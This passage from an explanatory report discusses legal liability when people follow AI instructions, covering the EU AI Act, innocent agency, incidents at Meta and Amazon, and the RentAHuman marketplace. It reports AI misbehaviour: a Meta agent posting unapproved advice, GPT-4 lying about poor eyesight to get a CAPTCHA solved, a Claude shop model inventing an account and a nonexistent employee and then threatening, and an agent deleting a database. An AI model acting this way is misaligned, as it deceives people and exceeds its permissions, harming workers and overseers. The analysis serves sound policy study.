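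Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will try to meet the duty by just printing a notice. A notice may achieve little, since Skitka's crews benefited from training but not noticeably from the word "Verify" on the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 should require measures that work, because it calls for effective oversight. They suggest that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias.

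Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong decision doesn't show bias, since careful people also make mistakes, and rerunning the situation as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses who examine working conditions and records, such as time stamps showing how quickly people approved each output. For some decisions, such as whether a shortlist of job candidates is fair, people also disagree about the right answer. The valve is an easier case because everybody can agree afterwards that it should have stayed open.

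If providers fear being sued or fined only for over-reliance, they may design systems that encourage people to reject too many correct instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the Act's silence about this opposite error as a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as people keep making the decisions. A worker whose colleagues reject a correct instruction to close a valve during a leak might object to that choice.

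### Why the valve may fall outside it

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the regulation as in force. Once the duties apply, they will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

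The plant's program may never be covered. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running electricity or water supplies, but not chemical plants. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, excluding those whose only purpose is to assist users or make work more efficient. The amendments also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly.

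A program that detects dangerous leaks in pressure equipment, which is still on the main list, could qualify. A language model sold as a helpful guide for repair workers probably wouldn't, even if a wrong step in its instructions could kill one of them.

Article 14 also protects only oversight, and the person carrying out a procedure isn't necessarily the one overseeing the system. The plant could assign oversight to an engineer in the control room, train that engineer well, and still leave the technician at the valve with only two minutes. The amended Act requires companies to support the AI literacy of staff who use such systems, but no longer to ensure a sufficient level of it. EU countries may keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so national safety law may protect the technician better.

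### When a score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has held that an automated score can count as a decision even when a human formally makes the final one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law prohibits automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with some exceptions.

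According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a bank employee has real power to depart from the score. They conclude that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. Training staff about automation bias does not change this if they keep following the score.

The ruling is a poor basis for calling the valve message a decision, because Article 22 concerns personal data and a flow reading isn't about anyone. It would apply more naturally if the plant's program scored technicians on how promptly they obeyed and managers dismissed those with low scores. The ruling also doesn't require anyone to pay compensation for a burn. Dan's lawyer could still borrow the reasoning of the court, which considered how strongly people rely on an output as well as who had the final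 say.

### Blaming an autonomous machine

Companies have occasionally tried to blame the software. Jake Moffatt followed wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot about claiming a bereavement fare, and the airline refused to honour it. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded him C$812. The tribunal also saw no reason why he should have checked the chatbot's advice against another page of the same website. Moffatt was a customer who lost only his own money, but that reasoning would also help any worker whose employer provides both an instruction and the document that contradicts it.

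A California statute, AB 316, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or present evidence that another person was at fault. The software company therefore couldn't blame its program for Dan's burns, but it could blame the technician, and the statute may make that argument more attractive by ruling out the other.

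Medsker and Virmani warn that a compulsory human review step often gives the company a legal defence and a person to blame, without giving that person enough information or time to stop a mistake.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar view of autonomy at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026), he said that he would resist talk of agents that "break loose", and that in many such incidents the logs would show that people had instructed the agents to do what they did. He added that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences".

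His comparison works best when a person directs a tool, but at the plant the tool gave the technician her instructions. Someone who took the remark literally might still see her as the person wielding the hammer and blame her. Ferguson was talking about companies, and nothing he said suggests that he would do so. But the remark shows how easily a rule against blaming machines can lead to blaming whoever was using them.

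Ferguson's account of the logs also doesn't fit every incident. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a small company's database despite written safety rules. Brinsa still holds people responsible because they had left the agent a password-like token that allowed the deletion.

Brinsa notes that the remarks describe one official's approach to enforcement and are not law. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices and wouldn't compensate Dan. Ferguson has also been cautious about holding toolmakers liable. In 2024 he objected to a case against Rytr, an AI writing service, arguing that a provider isn't liable merely because customers could misuse its product. The FTC set aside the order in that case in December 2025. Ferguson's emphasis on logs may be more useful to injured people. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan expects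 companies to need records of who authorised a task and what limits applied, and Dan's lawyer would want the same records.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that it is still unclear whether American law would make the developer or the deployer pay when an AI agent causes harm, and sometimes both may have to. Li describes a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. In 2024 a California court let a discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Li writes as if the software were the agent, but the court's theory concerned the company.

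Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This would help people like Dan when a careful developer's program is wrong. A developer can also measure its error rate across many customers and spread the cost through its prices. The objection is that a developer can't set a plant's time limits or install its thermometers, and a plant that expected the developer to pay might take less care. Letting the developer recover part of what it pays from a careless plant would meet much of this objection, if workers' compensation law allows it.

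### Innocent agency

Under criminal law, a person who uses someone unaware of the crime to carry it out can be guilty as though they had done it themselves. Lawyers call the unaware person an innocent agent. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and called it medicine. The nurse put the bottle on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder, with the boy as the innocent agent.

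American law has similar rules. Under the Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, a person is guilty of an offence if she has the required guilty mind and causes an innocent person to carry out the act. Suppose a saboteur deliberately injures Dan by tampering with the flow meter so that the program instructs the technician to close valve 12. The saboteur is guilty of the assault even though the deception passed through a program, and the technician is as innocent as the child.

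But the rule moves guilt from one person to another only if the other person is culpable. Nobody intended the meter to drift, and the program had no intentions that a court would recognise. The software company's manager sold the program knowing it had a flaw, but that isn't the same as using the technician to burn somebody. If the technician had realised what would happen and closed the valve anyway, she would not be an innocent agent, and prosecutors could charge her for her own act.

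Carelessness can still be a crime under other rules. The Swiss court convicted Skyguide's managers over the Überlingen collision for their own negligence, without treating the controller as their instrument. In Britain, an employer commits an offence by failing to protect workers as far as reasonably practicable, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent to harm. These offences suit the valve case much better than innocent agency does.

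The gap is widest for crimes that require intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that, for this reason, American hacking laws fit AI agents badly. If an agent pursuing a harmless goal persuaded an unsuspecting employee to open a system that neither had permission to enter, the employee would lack a guilty mind, and everybody who built or deployed the agent might too. Stanciuc reports a similar warning from another law professor, Gabriel Weil, that an agent might do something the law would punish in a person, and there could be nobody to hold liable.

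## AI agents that act through people

An AI agent that has no permission to change a company's systems can still change them if an employee with that permission follows its advice. Something like this happened at Meta and at Amazon in March 2026. Each tool seems only to have been answering a question, and each company had given its staff the tool that misled them.

### The reply on Meta's forum

The Information first reported a security incident at Meta, using internal messages and an incident report, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added the company's response. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The answer should have gone only to that engineer, but the agent posted it on the forum without approval. An employee, probably the one who had asked the question,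 followed the agent's incorrect advice.

For about two hours, Meta staff could then open company and user data they weren't authorized to see. The Verge reports just under two hours, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports just over. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said nobody had mishandled user data.

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent had done nothing except answer a question. Clayton said the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". Clayton added that a footer disclosed that a bot had written the answer, and that the employee's reply on the thread showed they knew this.

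That may all be true, but "known better" is an odd standard for someone who had to ask. People post questions on forums because they don't know the answer, which also makes a wrong one hard for them to recognise. The complaint about "other checks" is more reasonable, because an engineer can try a change that affects who can see user data on a test system first, or ask whoever manages permissions. But Meta hasn't published the advice or said what checks were available, so outsiders can't judge how easy the mistake was to catch.

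The footer also left out that the agent had posted the answer without approval, and nothing else on the page showed this. An answer usually appears on a work forum because a colleague thought it was worth posting, and the agent removed that check. The employee knew that a bot had written this answer but may have assumed that the engineer who ran the bot had approved it.

Other people could have prevented the incident too. Whoever built the forum connection could have blocked posts that no person had approved, and whoever designed the permissions could have required a second person to confirm any change that opened user data to more staff. Clayton's statement mentions only the engineer, which makes the engineer resemble a moral crumple zone. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, described the problem better when he told ITPro that the agent had needed no special access and "just needed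 a human to trust its output".

### The outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site broke down several times in early March. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon says only one of the outages it reviewed involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

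The chain of events therefore began with people, because somebody wrote a page that was presumably correct at the time and nobody updated or deleted it. The tool inferred advice from the page, the engineer followed that advice, and part of the shop stopped working. Amazon has not said which outage this was or what the advice was.

Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and describes it as a "user error" whose effects its systems allowed to spread too far. But an AI tool supplied the wrong advice, so it is hard to see how the cause could be unrelated to AI. Perhaps Amazon means that the tool worked normally and the page was at fault. The company that sold the leak program could likewise blame the drifted flow meter, but its program still sent the technician the wrong message. Amazon's admission about its own systems is more useful than anything in Meta's statement because it identifies something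 Amazon can fix.

Whether the engineer should have known better depends on what the tool displayed. Someone who opens an old wiki page can often see the date of the last edit, or notice that it mentions a system the company no longer uses. A conclusion that the tool draws from the page may include neither clue. If the tool linked to the page, the engineer was much like Ben, who had a thermometer and didn't look at it, but if it gave only the conclusion, the engineer was closer to Ana, who had nothing to look at.

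Journalists and Amazon disagree about how far AI was involved in the other outages. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that described safeguards for new uses of generative AI as "not yet fully established". If so, it's difficult to blame an engineer for failing to follow them.

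Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. However, NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" in which changes to 335 critical systems need two reviews. Both can be true if the reviews apply to every change, whether or not an AI suggested it.

### How an agent hires a stranger

The engineers at Meta and Amazon worked for the company that gave them the tool, but an agent can also recruit people who have no connection with whoever runs it. In an early example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that, in a safety test run with help from researchers, GPT-4 had persuaded a Taskrabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight.

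On 1 February 2026, the software developers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how a developer connects an agent to the site and the agent searches for people by location, skill and hourly rate. The agent can message one of them, or post a "bounty", a public listing with instructions and a price, and choose among the applicants. The jobs include collecting parcels, taking photographs and attending events.

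The worker then does the job and uploads proof, typically a photo that records the time or place. The site holds the payment in escrow until the customer accepts the work. In Becher's description, the agent checks the photo, and its approval automatically triggers the payment. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the company's home page in December 2026, tells customers to compare the proof with the task before they release the money. Both descriptions include a check that the worker did the task as listed, but neither includes a check that the task itself was safe or sensible.

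### How much of the work is real

By December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but there is little work for that many people. In March, Becher reported about 590,000 workers and 11,300 active bounties, and Tani reported more than 5,500 completed jobs. Even if a different worker did each job, only about 1 in 100 registered workers had done any.

The number of separate tasks is probably far below 11,300. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings that the site made public on 20 February. These offered 12,049 places in total, because a single listing can hire hundreds of people to do the same thing, such as following a social media account. The site's home page showed the same number as its total of bounties, so that total apparently referred to places.

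Few of the places led to work. The paper's counts imply that requesters had filled 295 of the 12,049 places, or about 2.4 per cent, although one of its tables gives 0.8 per cent. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had filled no places. One of the researchers did the task in one listing, which was to follow an Instagram page and send a screenshot, but was never accepted or paid. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing.

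It is also unclear how many of the customers are AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings were posted through the site's software connections rather than its web pages. People can use those connections too, but some accounts posted faster than people usually type, including one that put up 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Other agents may have used the web pages, which would make the true number higher. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", so workers could learn almost nothing from the label.

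By the end of May, posters' labels varied more. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found 72 from posters labelled as agents or bots, under only 20 names. Customers had cancelled more than half of the 779. Two competing sites had almost no listings.

AI agents can hire people, and some probably do, but on a small scale and often for publicity. That could change quickly if agents become better at running projects that need someone physically present.

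### Who answers for the task

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, asks who the worker's contract is with. An agent can't be a party to it, so legally the contract must be with someone else, such as the agent's maker, the account holder or RentAHuman itself. *AI’s latest side hustle*, in the personnel managers' magazine HRD, points out that the developer may be anonymous, in another country and paying in cryptocurrency.

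RentAHuman's home page explains escrow and proof, but does not mention who pays if a worker is hurt or hurts someone else. Established gig platforms usually try to stay out of such disputes. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* disclaim any control over the "quality, timing, legality" of tasks, and state that an agreement between a client and a worker creates no liability for the company. Under that clause, a worker on an ordinary platform can still sue the client, but if the client is an agent whose owner nobody can find, the worker could have no one to sue.

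### Shops and laundromats

Some agents direct people as part of running a business. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid a person to deliver more beer when it detected that supplies were running low. *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company by its investor Y Combinator, lists an "AI-managed laundromat" among the company's experiments. RentAHuman hopes to learn how agents hire workers and recover from failures, but the profile gives no results.

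Anthropic published a fuller account of a similar experiment in 2025. For about a month, one of its Claude models ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and asked staff at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, to refill the shelves. The shop lost money. At one point the model told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service.

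These mistakes did little damage, mainly because the staff around the shop knew they were working for an AI, knew which companies had set it up, and could walk over and ask about a strange request. A stranger hired for a single delivery would have none of those advantages. Newer models are also much more capable than the one in the shop, so their wrong instructions may be rarer and less obviously absurd.

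### A protocol in a laboratory

People can also carry out untested AI instructions with good results. In December 2025 OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, described an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine laboratory procedure for copying DNA. Scientists carried out the steps and reported the results, which the model used to propose further changes. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

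Like the engineer at Meta, the scientists did not know in advance which of the model's steps would work. But they were running an experiment, so they compared each version with the original, and a bad version wasted only some materials and time. At Meta, the first trial of the advice was on a system that held real user data.

Some protocols are unsafe to try even in a laboratory. If a step is dangerous while someone is doing it, measuring the result afterwards does not help, so the scientist has to recognise the hazard beforehand. The organisers had chosen a harmless procedure, and the people carrying it out were trained to judge it. Someone following an AI-written protocol in a garage might be unable to choose a harmless procedure or to judge the one they have.

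### What pilots and nurses can rely on

A pilot who obeys a collision advisory relies on years of simulation and monitoring by other people. At UCSF, a doctor and a pharmacist handled the program's order before the nurse did, though both let the overdose through. But when an agent writes new advice to answer one forum question, the person who follows it may be the first to consider it seriously.

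That person also doesn't know how often such advice is wrong. Testing can establish an error rate, but only with many cases. If a tool gives n answers without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. After 300 correct answers, it might still be wrong one time in 100. To show that it errs less than once in 10,000 answers, a company would need about 30,000 answers without a mistake. The questions would have to be similar, and the count would start again whenever the developer replaced the model. An agent that answers whatever people ask rarely builds such a record on any single type of question.

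An agent can also give reasons for each step and reply to objections, unlike a collision-avoidance system, which only announces "climb, climb". This helps when the reasons lead to something the reader can check, such as the page the advice came from. But a long technical answer contains many details that are easy to confirm, like the security chatbot's correct directions to settings in the experiment by Lit and colleagues, so the reader can come to trust the answer a lot before reaching the part that matters.

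A worker hired for one errand may be unable to tell that it serves a harmful goal, even with unlimited time. JURIST describes how an agent could split such a goal, such as learning a person's daily movements, into small observations by different workers. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to photograph a front door comes from a stalker and is worded exactly like a request from an estate agent. Careful reading would not change the one in 10,000 chance that a given request is harmful, so a worker could stop the stalker only by also refusing the 9,999 harmless requests.

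Only someone who sees the tasks together can do better. A platform could look for several tasks about the same address, although a careful stalker would use several accounts. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on their 303 listings, and the rules flagged 52 with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after reading the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules also check each listing separately, so they would miss a plan whose parts all look innocent.

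If a person planned the harm and the police can find that person, the law of innocent agency can make the planner guilty instead of the workers. JURIST describes a harder case in which a user gives an agent a broad, lawful goal and the agent produces an unlawful instruction that the user never wrote or expected. The worker then has no guilty employer to point to and may have nobody to ask before starting, unlike the nurse, who could have waited for the head nurse.

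### Five remedies

People who worry about these problems have suggested naming a responsible person, disclosing that an AI wrote the instruction and why, keeping a record, giving the person who carries out the instruction time and means to check it, and protecting anyone who refuses. The table gives a rough judgement of what each measure would have done, based on the little the two companies have disclosed.

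| Remedy | At Meta | At Amazon | For a hired stranger | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named human principal | Might have prevented it, if software enforced it | Little effect, unless the wiki page had an owner too | Gives the worker someone to ask and to sue | Approval becomes a formality |
| Disclosure of AI origin and purpose | Origin already disclosed | Might have helped if it included the source and its age | Useful if the requester is honest | Loss of confidentiality |
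| A record of instructions | Helps only afterwards | Helps only afterwards | Helps to trace the requester | Loss of privacy |
| Time and means to check | Probably would have prevented it | Probably would have prevented it | Little help with split tasks | Delay |
| A protected right to refuse | Probably no effect | Probably no effect | Helps when the worker sees a danger | Lost work and false claims |

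A named principal is a person who answers for what an agent asks others to do. At Meta, a rule requiring a named principal would not have been enough, because the agent was already supposed to get approval and posted without it. The forum's software would have had to reject the post until a person signed it. Even then, the engineer who ran the agent might have approved the wrong advice, since nothing suggests they knew the right answer either.

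It isn't obvious who should be named as responsible for an AI agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that courts could apply ordinary agency law, with the customer as the principal and the company that provides the AI as the customer's agent. If that company exceeded its authority, a court might ask whether the customer had accepted the result afterwards. Workers shouldn't have to wait for a court to decide who is responsible. A marketplace could require every account to name one person or company that accepts responsibility, and check their identity before the first listing. Some customers would leave, including honest ones who value their privacy, and others would pay someone else to be named. If an employer names a junior employee who has no power to stop the agent, that employee could also become another scapegoat.

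Disclosure did not prevent the incident at Meta, where the footer identified the author as a bot and the employee knew it. A footer reading "no person has checked this answer" would have been more informative, though people might soon ignore that too. For the Amazon engineer, the most useful disclosure would probably have been a link to the wiki page with the date of its last edit. Such a link is easy to provide when the tool draws on only a few documents, but harder when an answer combines hundreds of them or comes from what the model learned in training.

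For hired workers, the purpose of a task matters more than whether an AI wrote the listing. A person asked to photograph a door could better decide whether to accept if she knew the photo was for a house sale. But a dishonest requester would lie, and some honest ones have good reasons for secrecy. A restaurant chain that sends people to test its service doesn't want them to tell the staff. Such a company could tell the platform the purpose and let the worker know only that the platform has checked it. Checking would cost the platform money and make it harder for the platform to argue that it has no responsibility for the task.

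A record would help investigators see what the tool wrote, what it drew on and what the engineer saw. It would not have prevented either incident, because people don't read such records before following advice. The two versions of the Amazon document suggest that nobody who might want to edit the record should be in charge of keeping it.

Marketplaces collect a lot of information about workers. YeckehZaare found that 31 per cent of the task listings asked for proof of identity, 37 per cent asked for photographs, and nearly half required some action in the physical world. Workers get much less information about the customer, and the labels meant to identify agents are unverified. A fairer system would record the customer's identity and full instructions as carefully as the worker's photographs. However, this would create another store of sensitive information that somebody could steal or misuse.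 Limiting how long the platform keeps it would reduce that risk, but would give an injured person less time to make a claim.

Time and means to check would probably have made the biggest difference at both companies. An engineer who can try a change on a test system, or apply it to 1 per cent of the site first, doesn't need to recognise bad advice by reading it. The two reviews that NDTV describes serve a similar purpose but take longer. Suppose every change gets two 20-minute reviews, one change in 1,000 would cause a serious outage, and the reviewers between them catch half of those. The company then spends about 1,300 hours of work for each outage it prevents. That is worthwhile if the outage would close Amazon's checkout for six hours, but not if it would only affect the canteen menu.

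Two reviewers who ask the same AI tool whether a change is safe may both get false reassurance from the same outdated page. Limiting what a single change can do avoids this problem, because the limit works even when everyone believes the advice. Such a limit also fits Amazon's explanation that its systems let the error spread too far. The drawback is that engineers will sometimes have to wait for permission during an emergency that a quick change would have resolved.

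A right to refuse would have done little for either engineer. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone ordered them to follow the advice, and they mainly lacked a reason to refuse, rather than permission. Still, the argument for requiring pilots to obey a collision advisory doesn't apply to an agent that writes new steps for each job.

Workers on a marketplace can formally turn down any task, but customers can easily replace anyone who asks awkward questions. There were about 50 registered workers for every place in March. A worker who stops halfway because the job looks dangerous gets nothing, as the customer releases the money only for finished work. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that the platform prevent customers from closing a task after people have applied unless they pay or formally reject the work. The platform could also pay part of the price to anyone who stops for a stated safety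 reason, for example half, which would be $12.50 at the median price of $25 that Mehta and Deshkumar found. Some people would accept jobs just to claim this payment, so the platform would need to limit the number of claims and investigate frequent ones.
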